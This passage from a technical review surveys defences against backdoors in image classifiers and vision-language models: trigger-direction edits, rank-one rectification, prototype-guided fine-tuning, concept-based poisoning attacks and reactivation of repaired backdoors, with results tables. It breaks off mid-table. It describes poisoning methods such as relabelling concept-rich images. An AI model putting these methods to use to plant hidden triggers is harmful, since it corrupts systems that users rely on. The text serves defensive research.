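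A single vector of 768 numbers may describe such a trigger badly, since the cat's ear in one patch and its bow in another are different features. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger caused no problems on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 models may have used more than one direction. Removing several at once would test that, but it might also damage useful features.

### Lost accuracy on the target class

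The results for individual CIFAR-100 models at a 5% poisoning rate show details that the averages don't. The last two columns give accuracy on clean images from one class, apparently the target class. The paper labels these columns only as recall, but the whole-number percentages fit a class with 100 test images.

| Attack | Attack success rate, before → after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy after | Target class before | Target class after |
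|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 → 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 91 | 70 |
| Blended | 99.5 → 53.9 | 22.8 | 81.9 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 → 0.0 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 → 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 | 89 | 74 |
| Bpp | 98.2 → 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 73 | 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 → 0.0 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 90 | 0 |

After the edit, the TrojanNN model's attack success rate was 0.0%, but the model also recognised no genuine images of the target class. The 0.0% is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed the backdoor specifically. Overall clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%.

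For WaNet, the model assigned too many clean images to the target class before the edit, about 158 for a class with 100 members. After the edit it assigned too few, about 15. The class's precision, the share of images assigned to it that belong there, rose from 47.5% to 93.3%.

These losses could occur because the trigger's direction overlaps with the target class's, and this overlap is likely to grow towards the output. That explanation fits TrojanNN, whose trigger reaches [CLS] late, but not WaNet, whose trigger reaches it early. The losses were smaller on TinyImageNet, where target-class accuracy at a poisoning rate of 10% fell from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 70% for WaNet.

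The table also helps show how much of the gap between clean and recovered accuracy comes from the trigger distorting the picture. The gap is about one point for BadNets and WaNet, as expected from a small patch and a slight warp. It is 8 to 9 points for SSBA and Bpp, and 26 for TrojanNN. Distortion could account for much of these larger gaps, but its share is unknown without a control model. For the blended trigger, most of the gap comes from the surviving backdoor.

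### The need to know the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues say plainly that they do not intend the method as a defence, because it requires a known trigger.

One proposed test for backdoors needs no images and takes about a minute per model. For each class, it takes the vector of final-layer weights that produce the class's score and measures how strongly the early layers write along that vector. Early layers aren't normally expected to write much evidence for one particular class, so a class with an unusually high value is suspect. The test easily detected WaNet and Bpp, was often borderline for SSBA, and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. When it works, it identifies the target class but not the trigger's direction.

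### Scaling weights by their activations

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, tried to do without the trigger, and ran into the loss of the target class much more severely. Their method edits the second half of a convolutional network in three steps:

1. Run a small set of new images through the network, with the trigger added if the owner knows it, and average the activations at each layer.
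2. Standardise each layer's averages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call the result $s$.
3. Multiply each weight by the factor $1 - 0.5\,s$ for the corresponding activation.

The edit leaves weights unchanged if their activation is average, sets them to zero if it is two standard deviations above the mean, and reverses their sign if it is four standard deviations above. It takes less than a second and works with as few as four images, but it can't distinguish the trigger from anything else that causes strong activations.

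Afterwards the network often stopped predicting the target class altogether. Hsieh and colleagues noticed this and added an optional repair step, which trains the edited network briefly on the same small set of images, using triggered copies as well if the trigger is known. The table gives attack success rate, clean accuracy and target-class accuracy, in that order, on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Trigger known | After the edit | After the repair |
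|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.0 / 65.5 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 59.9 / 42.1 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 0.3 / 59.2 / 0.1 | 23.1 / 61.8 / 55.0 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 0.0 / 71.2 / 0.0 | 4.4 / 70.2 / 65.5 |
| VGG16 | No | 0.0 / 70.1 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 72.2 / 57.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | Yes | 0.0 / 47.5 / 0.0 | 6.8 / 31.5 / 7.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | No | 0.0 / 11.1 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 31.4 / 4.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | Yes | 0.0 / 55.8 / 0.0 | 26.3 / 50.6 / 49.2 |
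| MobileNetV3 | No | 6.1 / 54.4 / 4.2 | 84.7 / 51.1 / 46.5 |

Before the edit, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 70.5%, with 61.4% on birds, the target class. After the edit with a known trigger, its accuracy on birds fell to zero, while its average accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from about 71.5% to 72.8%. So the edit's main effect on clean images was to stop the network from predicting "bird".

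The control, a network retrained without poisoned images, classified 4.0% of the triggered images as birds by ordinary mistake. An attack success rate of 0.0% after the edit is therefore too low, and suggests that the edit may have suppressed the bird class itself.

Repairing VGG16 without knowledge of the trigger, by training on clean images, restored the target class but also brought the attack success rate from 0.0% back to 92.2%, close to its original 96.3%. The backdoor must have survived the edit almost intact, because the network could not have relearned it from clean images. When the trigger was known, the repair could also use triggered images, and the attack success rate stayed at 4.4%.

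The repair did not always help. On CINIC-10, another ten-class dataset, it lowered the network's accuracy to chance, and on TinyImageNet it restored accuracy on the target class to only 4% with a known trigger.

Hsieh and colleagues rank methods by a score that multiplies the relative fall in attack success rate by the ratio of the network's clean accuracy to the retrained network's. The unrepaired ResNet-18 scores about 93 out of 100 even though it has lost a class, and they acknowledge this weakness. Another method, which fine-tunes the network to produce similar activations for clean and triggered copies of an image, scored about the same while keeping 58.1% accuracy on birds and 69.6% overall. But it needed the trigger and 5,000 images, and with 500 images the attack still succeeded 87% of the time. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) also fine-tunes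 the network, with a penalty when activations move towards the trigger.

### Mapping triggered features to clean ones

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, need only one triggered image and a cleaned copy of it. They treat a layer as a memory that turns an input vector $k$, the key, into an output vector $Wk$, the value. Let $k^*$ be the key from the triggered image and $v^*$ the value that the layer computes for the clean copy. The edit changes the weights so that $k^*$ produces $v^*$:

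$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The columns of $K$ are keys from the training images, and $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen to make $W'k^*$ close to $v^*$. Like orthogonalization, this rectifying edit is a rank-one change, meaning that it adds a column vector times a row vector to the weights. Orthogonalization removes a direction from all of the layer's outputs, whereas the rectifying edit changes the output according to how much the input resembles the triggered key.

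The matrix $C$ limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for clean images. Consider an invented layer with one output and weights $W = (1, 2)$, where the first input is a useful feature and the second responds to the trigger. The clean key $(1, 0)$ gives 1 and the triggered key $(1, 3)$ gives 7, which the edit should lower to 1. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the new weights would be $(0.4, 0.2)$, and the triggered key would give 1 but the clean key only 0.4. If the keys vary more along the first axis, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, the new weights are about $(0.93, 0.02)$. The triggered key still gives 1, and the clean key now gives 0.93.

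The researchers choose which layer to edit by gradually changing the triggered image into its clean copy and measuring how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the prediction. They edit the layer whose contribution aligns best with the direction $C^{-1}k^*$. They repeat this until the two images get nearly the same prediction or the loss of overall accuracy reaches a preset limit.

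They tested ResNet-18 networks with a half-transparent Firefox logo as the trigger, in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of those in ImageNet. The table gives overall accuracy followed by attack success rate:

| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 93.7 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 87.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.6 / 13.2 | 68.4 / 21.9 |
| Neuron pruning | 20 | 89.7 / 12.2 | 65.6 / 13.8 |
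| P-ClArC | 20 | 90.0 / 6.2 | 65.4 / 8.1 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.5 / 6.3 | 67.2 / 8.7 |
| Rank-one edit, final layer | 1 | 92.9 / 2.6 | 67.9 / 3.0 |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 1 | 93.7 / 1.3 | 66.8 / 1.6 |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.6 / 0.3 | 68.8 / 0.1 |

The edit also worked when the logo appeared in other positions. One network was trained with the logo at several positions. An edit based on one image with the logo in the bottom right corner cut the attack success rate to 6.4% for that position and to between 9% and 9.5% for the other positions tested.

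These are strong results for so little data, but Yang and colleagues report neither recovered accuracy nor accuracy on the target class. Recovery is plausible because the edit, unlike orthogonalization, is designed to reproduce the clean image's own activations. All the triggers were blended logos. A trigger that differs between images might require many keys, and an owner can't easily clean an image whose trigger is invisible.

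The researchers also used the logo as a confounder, adding it to half of one CIFAR-10 class without changing any labels. The original network classified 94.4% of that class correctly without the logo and 100% with it. With 20 images, the rank-one edit brought the two figures to 94.3% and 94.4%. P-ClArC brought them to 16.9% and 17.1%, which closes the gap but leaves most of the class misclassified. The test images all came from the confounded class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the logo still makes the network assign images from other classes to that class.

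Results on Waterbirds were more modest. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports in its supplement that correcting the model with ten cleaned images raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%. Gupta and colleagues started from almost the same figure and reached 76% to 84% by projection, though with a different kind of network. The supplement's comparison with retraining is not reliable, because it lists Group DRO at 63.6%, far below the 91.4% reported elsewhere.

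### What access to the training data adds

An owner who still has the poisoned training set can search it for triggered images without having the trigger or a cleaned copy of the set. *CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence of this kind, called Cluster Segregation Concealment. The owner trains a network on the suspect data as usual and records each image's activation at the second-to-last layer during a few early passes. According to the paper, networks learn the trigger faster than ordinary features, so the poisoned images soon form a separate cluster. A clustering algorithm groups similar activations, and the owner identifies the abnormal groups by their density and mix of classes.

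The owner then relabels the images in those groups as a "virtual" class that stands for no real object, freezes the earlier layers, and briefly trains the final layer to assign the trigger to this class. The network still detects the trigger but now classifies it as the virtual class, which is harmless.

In the paper's tests on four datasets with twelve attacks, CSC reduced the average attack success rate to near zero with minimal loss of clean accuracy and did better than nine other defences. Unlike orthogonalization, it does not have to delete anything that the target class might need. But a stop sign with a sticker would be assigned to the virtual class instead of its true class, so recovered accuracy should be close to zero by design. In a car, this would work as an alarm, but something else would still have to identify the sign.

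Access to the data helps only if the poisoned images stand out. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) dispute the assumption, made by leading methods for cleaning datasets, that triggers are easier to learn than ordinary features. CSC makes a similar assumption when it looks for clusters early in training. A trigger that the network learns slowly might therefore escape CSC, as the hidden-trigger attack escaped spectral signatures.

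## Backdoors triggered by ordinary visual concepts

Poisoned images are harder to find if the attacker adds nothing to them. Many training pictures already contain water, a mirror or a pair of sunglasses, and an attacker can relabel some of these pictures as the target class. The object then becomes what researchers call a semantic trigger. The result resembles a confounder, except that the labels are false.

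A semantic trigger also changes the goal of a repair. An edit can aim to remove a sticker's influence completely, but water is reasonable evidence that a blurry shape is a boat, so an ideal repair would remove only the influence that the attacker added.

### Relabelling images that contain a concept

In *C² Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) planted such backdoors in classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They added a classification layer to CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, and fine-tuned the new layer together with the encoder's last nine layers.

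Their concept confusion attack scores every training image for one concept, in most experiments using Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. It then relabels the highest-scoring 1% as the target class and leaves all pixels unchanged. In the paper's illustration the concept is water, and the backdoored network classifies a duck on water as a boat. The researchers assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, although the poisoning itself changes only labels. (The appendix gives the poisoning rate as 99%, presumably meaning the percentile of the cut-off.)

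The table gives the range over ten trigger concepts per dataset, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with a backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 96.4–97.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7 | 83.6–85.1 | 93.5–96.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 76.6 | 73.7–76.2 | 90.0–93.6 |

On CIFAR-10, relabelling just 0.1% of the training images, or 50 pictures, still gave a 100% attack success rate for all three concepts tested.

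These triggers are less ordinary than they sound. "Oven", "cushion" and "air conditioner" all worked as triggers, although few of CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles can show any of these objects. The 1% of images that score highest for "oven" are probably just those whose activations lie furthest along the oven vector. A person might not see what these images have in common, and a photo of a real oven might not activate the backdoor.

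The attack success rates may also be too high. For CIFAR-10, the target class was "airplane", and one of the trigger concepts was "airplane" too. Most images that score highest for this concept are presumably airplanes, so relabelling them changes little, and a network without a backdoor would also classify them as airplanes. The paper's formula for the poisoned set doesn't exclude images that already belong to the target class. The clean network's rate would show how much this matters, but the results table leaves that entry blank.

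### How existing defences fared

Hu and colleagues tried five defences, none of them an activation-level edit. ShrinkPad, the shrink-and-pad method that Ahlers and colleagues also tested, alters the image. So does the autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each picture from a compressed version. SCALE-UP flags images by how the prediction changes across altered copies. The other two are fine-tuning on clean data and ABL, which looks for training images with a suspicious loss and then trains the network to unlearn them. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in per cent, first for a BadNets patch and then for the concept attack:

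| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 96.1 / 96.4 | 96.2 / 93.6 |
| ShrinkPad | 1.6 / 100 | 1.2 / 94.3 | 0.4 / 84.7 |
| Autoencoder | 2.1 / 98.8 | 3.1 / 93.9 | 2.7 / 80.6 |
| SCALE-UP | 1.1 / 92.2 | 0.3 / 92.6 | 0.8 / 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 / 94.0 | 0.1 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 83.2 |
| ABL | 0.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 93.2 | 0.2 / 92.7 |

The first two defences presumably failed because the picture contains no added pattern for them to destroy. Two detectors that search for a small patch also missed the backdoors, probably for the same reason.

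The failure of fine-tuning is more surprising, because one would expect it to work better against the concept attack than against BadNets. Unlike an attacker's patch, water also appears in clean data, which should contain pictures of ducks on water labeled "duck" that contradict the backdoor's rule.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of concept may explain the result. The accuracy and attack success rate before any defence match those for the concept "airplane". If "airplane" was the trigger, even a perfect repair would leave the measured success rate near 100%. This explanation doesn't obviously apply to the other two datasets, where the clean data may have contained too few high-scoring images to undo the association.

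### Attacks on the concepts themselves

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of human-readable concepts, such as "has a striped wing", then computes the class from that list alone. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, attack such models by poisoning the concept labels in the training data. Their method, CAT, selects a few concepts that matter little for the target class. In some training examples, it marks these concepts as all present or all absent and changes the class label to the target.

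The trigger is then a pattern in the concept list. In controlled tests, Lai and colleagues inserted this pattern directly into the model's predicted concepts. A real attacker would have to produce it through the image, and when they did this with small image changes, the attack success rate was 53.3%. They report that the backdoor evaded Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for a small image change that makes the model assign pictures from other classes to one particular class.

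*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses natural concepts as triggers in models that write captions or answer questions about images. In one example, a surfboard in the image causes the model to insert a fixed phrase into the caption. As in the concept confusion attack, the attacker chooses which images to poison by how strongly they show the concept and does not change their pixels.

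### The conflict between removing a trigger and keeping a concept

When a trigger is also a legitimate concept, suppressing its direction could lower accuracy wherever the concept is useful. The same problem arises with a confounder that is valid evidence for another class. The claim about triggers is an inference, because Hu and colleagues did not test projection or subtraction on their backdoors.

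Suppose a network's score for "boat", relative to the strongest rival class, is the evidence from the object's shape plus a weight times the amount of water. The network predicts "boat" when this score is positive. Clean training gives water a weight of 1, and poisoning raises it to 5. A projection edit sets the amount of water to 0, its value in pictures without water.

| | Duck on water (shape −3, water 1) | Distant boat (shape −0.5, water 1) |
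|---|---|---|
| Clean training | −2 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned training | 2 | 4.5 |
| Poisoned training, then projection | −3 | −0.5 |

After the projection, the network classifies the duck correctly but no longer recognises the distant boat, which a clean network would recognise. Removing only 80% of the component along the water direction would reduce the effective weight to 1, and the network would classify both pictures correctly. But to choose that percentage, the owner would need to know how much of the weight came from the attacker. Other classes that rely on water would also lose 80% of that evidence.

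Applying the edit only to suspicious images doesn't solve this. A sticker detector can separate triggered images from ordinary ones, but a water detector also flags legitimate pictures of boats at sea. The backdoor can also cause errors without an attacker, because people often photograph ducks on water.

How much a projection would reduce accuracy probably depends on the concept. CAT deliberately selects concepts with little relevance to the target class, and these also tend to matter little for other classes, so suppressing them might do little harm. But Bareeva and colleagues measured severe accuracy losses when they suppressed ordinary background objects in their bird classifiers.

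A second attack by Shen and colleagues also suggests that suppressing concepts can cause serious errors. The researchers found the internal concepts that contribute most to the word "cat", set their activations to zero during training, and trained the model to reproduce the result. The model then described cats as other animals, such as dogs, although the training data for the attack contained no examples labelled as cats. The researchers intended this error, but a defender who suppressed a trigger concept closely tied to a class might cause the same kind of error by accident.

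### Fine-tuning away from the target class

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* proposes a method, PGBD, that doesn't need the trigger's direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025), gives more of the settings. PGBD uses activations to guide further training, which gradually changes the network's weights. It doesn't edit activations itself or remove a fixed direction.

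The owner needs the backdoored network, clean images equal to about 5% of the training set (2,500 for CIFAR-10), and the target class, which the researchers infer with Neural Cleanse. PGBD first computes a prototype for each class, which is roughly the average activation of its clean images at the last convolutional layer. More exactly, it groups each class's activations into three clusters and averages their centres. If $P_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ and $P_t$ that of the target class, the direction to avoid is

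$$V_c = P_t - P_c$$

This vector points from one class to another and is computed without triggered images. It can stand in for the trigger's direction because a triggered image of class $c$ has to look like the target class to the network. At the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet, $V_c$ aligned closely with the shift that real triggers caused.

The network then trains on the clean images with an extra penalty:

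$$L_p = \|a(x)-P_c\|^2,\qquad L_s=\frac{\nabla L_p\cdot V_c}{\|\nabla L_p\|\,\|V_c\|},\qquad L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_s$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation of an image from class $c$, $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, usually 10. The gradient of $L_p$ with respect to the activation is $2(a(x)-P_c)$, which points from the prototype $P_c$, the class average, to the image's activation. $L_s$ is therefore the cosine of the angle between this vector and the direction of the target class.

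For example, suppose the prototype for dogs is (1, 1) and the one for airplanes, the target class, is (4, 1). The direction to avoid is then (3, 0). A dog at (2, 1) is displaced from its prototype straight towards the airplanes, so its cosine is 1 and the penalty adds 10 to the loss. A dog at (1, 2) is displaced at a right angle to that direction, so its cosine is 0 and the penalty adds nothing. A dog at (0, 1) is displaced directly away from the airplanes, so its cosine is -1 and the penalty lowers the loss by 10.

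The penalty thus keeps falling as images move away from the target class, even after they have stopped leaning towards it. RR-ClArC's penalty, by contrast, is squared and reaches its minimum when the network is insensitive to the confounder. The cosine also ignores distance, so a dog at (1.1, 1) counts as much as one at (3, 1). Clean images scatter around their class average in all directions, and penalizing half of this scatter could plausibly reduce clean accuracy.

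PGBD relies on the same overlap between the trigger and the target class that seems to have impaired recognition of that class in some orthogonalized models. It can limit this damage because the classification loss keeps training the model to classify images correctly, including clean images of the target class.

Training takes 35 passes through the clean data, at 35 to 45 seconds each, or 20 to 26 minutes on one graphics card. PGBD updates the prototypes every five passes because the activations change as the network learns. It also maps the prototypes into the activation space of DINO, a large pretrained vision model, before computing the directions. This mapping preserved more accuracy on clean images but left the attack success rate slightly higher.

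### Results on patches, distributed patterns and faces

Three other methods in the comparison train the network further on clean data. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it as a teacher for the original. I-BAU searches for image changes that cause errors and trains the network to resist them. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

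The first six rows below are for CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1%. BadNets and Trojan use patches, and the next four attacks spread their trigger across the picture. "Signal" is a clean-label attack. The last three rows are for faces. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent:

| Trigger | Before | NAD | I-BAU | FT-SAM | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3 / 88.9 | 92.6 / 4.9 | 89.6 / 1.8 | 92.3 / 1.1 | 90.7 / 0.8 |
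| Trojan | 93.0 / 100 | 93.1 / 99.8 | 63.9 / 10.4 | 93.0 / 88.1 | 83.6 / 6.8 |
| Blended | 93.1 / 92.9 | 80.8 / 3.8 | 81.5 / 2.3 | 93.0 / 49.7 | 86.1 / 4.9 |
| Signal | 92.9 / 89.0 | 81.8 / 6.8 | 89.2 / 18.0 | 93.2 / 37.5 | 87.2 / 0.3 |
| WaNet | 90.0 / 97.6 | 93.3 / 10.9 | 90.9 / 1.3 | 93.7 / 0.1 | 88.5 / 2.4 |
| Input-Aware | 90.5 / 91.0 | 93.0 / 80.5 | 91.5 / 10.2 | 93.1 / 8.0 | 89.4 / 2.7 |
| Sunglasses | 93.3 / 86.2 | 70.4 / 40.4 | 90.5 / 82.9 | 89.4 / 26.0 | 71.7 / 5.0 |
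| Tattoo | 78.4 / 72.1 | 84.6 / 18.5 | 82.9 / 23.6 | 92.3 / 9.2 | 86.5 / 2.4 |
| Mask | 69.2 / 99.7 | 28.1 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 59.0 | 75.9 / 48.2 | 63.5 / 3.3 |

PGBD was the most consistent method, reducing every attack success rate in the table to under 7%. Each of the other methods left at least one trigger with a success rate near or above 50%. On CIFAR-10, PGBD lowered clean accuracy by one to nine points. It also cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to 0.3% on a version of BadNets designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones in activation space.

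PGBD was less effective on TinyImageNet, where it left attack success rates of 14% to 21% and lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 16 points. NAD, I-BAU and FT-SAM were much worse at stopping the attacks, which still succeeded more than 63% of the time in every case.

The images for the face triggers come from a public collection of celebrity photographs, from which the researchers chose ten people per trigger. Only the sunglasses occur naturally in the photographs. The tattoos and masks are Snapchat filters, with one tattoo design and four mask designs.

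For sunglasses, PGBD lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 71.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 98.3%, but the attack still worked 74.5% of the time. PGBD's clean accuracy was also lower than ordinary fine-tuning's by 6 points for tattoos and 10 points for masks. These gaps suggest that the penalty causes much of the loss. PGBD also used a penalty of 25 for sunglasses, two and a half times the usual strength.

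Scarce data may have contributed. The sunglasses set averaged 53 pictures per person, or about 530 in total. If PGBD used 5% of them, as it did on the other datasets, it computed the prototypes from about 27 clean pictures, fewer than three per person.

The paper ranks methods by averaging the share of clean accuracy kept and the share of the attack success rate removed, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. On sunglasses, PGBD scores 0.86 and FT-SAM 0.83, but they make very different trade-offs. FT-SAM kept nearly all the clean accuracy but let about a quarter of the attacks through. The comparison somewhat favours PGBD, because A and colleagues adjusted its settings for each face trigger and mostly ran the other methods with their defaults. An owner who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make those adjustments.

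A variant that needs no target class treats each class as the target in turn. It cut the attack success rate for sunglasses to 1.7% but lowered clean accuracy to 63.3%. Another variant, which computes its directions from a reconstructed trigger, left the attack success rate for masks at 56.7%, probably because one reconstructed pattern can't represent several kinds of mask. Other results for these variants need checking, because three pairs of numbers in the face rows are identical to numbers for attacks on CIFAR-100.

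The results include neither recovered accuracy nor accuracy on the target class. Accuracy on the target class matters because the penalty pushes other classes away from the target, which could make the network predict the target too often or too rarely. Recovered accuracy matters more than usual for sunglasses, because celebrities also wear them when there is no attack. Plots of the activations show triggered images moving back towards their own classes, but they don't show how many people in sunglasses the network identifies correctly.

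The face experiments also leave out the hardest part of the conflict. Sunglasses are weak evidence of who someone is, so a network can ignore them without losing much accuracy. These experiments do not test PGBD against the concept confusion attack, whose trigger can be as useful to a classifier without a backdoor as water is for recognising a boat.

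## Whether a model stays vulnerable after its trigger is neutralised

A backdoor may remain in a model even when its original trigger no longer works. An attacker might activate it with a different pattern, or it might return when someone trains the model further. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mainly on models repaired by fine-tuning.

### Many patterns, one region

Abad and colleagues argue that poisoned training creates a "backdoor region" in activation space. The trigger moves an image's activation into this region, and other patterns, which they call alternative triggers, can do the same. They compare the network to a hash function, which maps a huge number of inputs to far fewer outputs, so different inputs can produce the same output. Their networks reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 512 by the last layer before the class scores. Fine-tuning a network to ignore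 one trigger might therefore stop that trigger from moving activations into the region while alternative triggers still can.

The researchers give an informal argument, which they call a proof, that alternative triggers must exist. The trigger shifts most activations in roughly the same direction, and the final layer's weights for the target class have a large component along that direction. Any change to an image that shifts its activation the same way will therefore raise the target class's score. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the model having been poisoned. Every class in every network has directions that raise its score, and small changes to an image can shift its activation along them, producing what is called an adversarial image.

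The definition of the region has the same weakness. In one place, the paper defines it as all activations that the network assigns to the target class. Even in an unpoisoned network, that region contains genuine members of the class and every adversarial image that the network misclassifies as one. The claim is informative only if the region is narrower than this and exists because of the poisoning.

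### Results after BAN, NAD and unlearning

Abad and colleagues searched for alternative triggers by gradually changing an image's pixels, up to a fixed limit, to make the target class more likely and move the activation along the trigger's direction. The search requires the network's weights and produces a separate pattern for each image. They left to future work the question of whether a single pattern could work on many images.

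They tested ResNet-18 networks repaired with two defences. BAN fine-tunes a network on clean images while deliberately disturbing its neurons, because such disturbances tend to push a backdoored network towards the target class. For NAD, the teacher was a network trained on the unpoisoned dataset, which few owners would have. The table gives the success rate of the original trigger followed by that of the search, in per cent, on CIFAR-10:

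| Attack | Before any defence | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3 / 99.8 | 11.7 / 80.9 | 8.9 / 63.4 |
| Blended | 84.0 / 99.5 | 9.4 / 87.5 | 7.9 / 79.1 |
| WaNet | 60.3 / 100 | 8.6 / 82.0 | 10.4 / 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 88.3 / 92.4 | 21.1 / 74.2 | 10.4 / 85.0 |

The original triggers were probably even less effective after the defences than these figures suggest. On networks without a backdoor, the paper reports attack success rates of about 10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.5% for TinyImageNet. These rates match the share of images in each class, so the test images probably included members of the target class. A network that ignored the trigger would then still have an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10.

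The researchers also tried unlearning, fine-tuning the backdoored network on triggered images with their true labels. This largely preserved clean accuracy and brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance, except for the Input-Aware backdoor, which it did not fully remove. Alternative triggers found before unlearning often still worked afterwards, and new searches on the unlearned network often succeeded too.

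In another experiment, Abad and colleagues applied unlearning to the alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, those triggers still succeeded 96% to 99% of the time for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Triggers found by a new search succeeded about as often. Abad and colleagues conclude that the region is too broad to remove by unlearning one trigger at a time. But the result would look the same if the triggers had never used the backdoor, because five passes of fine-tuning were too few to protect the network against adversarial images in general.

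### A comparison with clean networks

In the main experiments, the search could make large changes to an image, moving each colour value of each pixel up or down by as much as 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The appendix gives a default limit of 8, and the paper doesn't specify which limit applied after BAN and NAD.

With a limit of 32, an ordinary targeted attack, which tries only to make the target class more likely and ignores the trigger's direction, matched or beat the guided search on ResNet-18 for all four attacks on all three datasets. Abad and colleagues recognise that such an attack may succeed without using the backdoor, so they added the trigger's direction to their search. The guided search did align activations more closely with that direction. But they measured the alignment at the last layer before the class scores, where the activations of any image misclassified as the target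 class may tend to move the same way.

Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, so the search lacks a control. They tested such networks only with the original triggers.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, include this control for a related search. They looked for a single small change that would make the original trigger work again when added to every triggered image. The limit was 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13 out of 255. They tested networks repaired with six defences, including NAD, after seven attacks. In one version, the attacker knows the network's weights. In the other, the attacker can only submit images and see the scores. The table gives average success rates in per cent:

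| Network and dataset | Weights known: clean network | Weights known: repaired network | Scores only: clean network | Scores only: repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the search worked almost as well on clean ResNet-18 networks as on repaired ones. The small difference is partly due to Neural Cleanse, one of the six defences, which had left four of the seven backdoors fully working. Excluding Neural Cleanse, the repaired networks average 93.2% when the attacker knows the weights and 57.6% when the attacker sees only the scores. Clean networks average 57.0% when the attacker sees only the scores.

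Abad and colleagues' search should be even more effective on clean networks, because it can tailor the pattern to each image. Its success rates of 63% to 87% on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of a surviving backdoor. The TinyImageNet results are more convincing, because the repaired networks were about 30 percentage points more vulnerable than the clean ones in both versions of the test.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of a backdoor remains in a repaired network's activations. They pick the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network and compare their activations on triggered images with those of the same neurons in another network. If $S_\ell$ is the similarity at layer $\ell$ and $N$ the number of layers, their backdoor existence coefficient is

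$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S_\ell(\text{repaired, backdoored})-S_\ell(\text{clean, backdoored})}{1-S_\ell(\text{clean, backdoored})}$$

The coefficient is 0 if a network's activations are no closer to the backdoored network's than a clean network's are, and 1 if they match the backdoored network's. It stayed high for many repaired networks whose attack success rate was near zero, and the backdoor was usually easier to reactivate in networks with higher coefficients.

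Some of this similarity may come from shared weights rather than the backdoor. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so most of its neurons probably keep their old roles. In a clean network trained separately, the neuron in the same position may respond to something else. Applying the same measure to neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the score comes from the shared starting weights.

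### Adversarial images in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues tested more directly whether adversarial images use a backdoor, in unrepaired vision transformers. They changed each colour value in clean images by at most 8 out of 255, aiming only to make the network's answer wrong. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between the shift this caused in the [CLS] token and the trigger's direction. They compared the images that ended up in the target class with those that ended up in other classes.

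The table gives average cosines for CIFAR-100 models with a poisoning rate of 10%, first for images that moved to the target class and then for the rest:

| Trigger | Images that moved to the target class, out of 3,200 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
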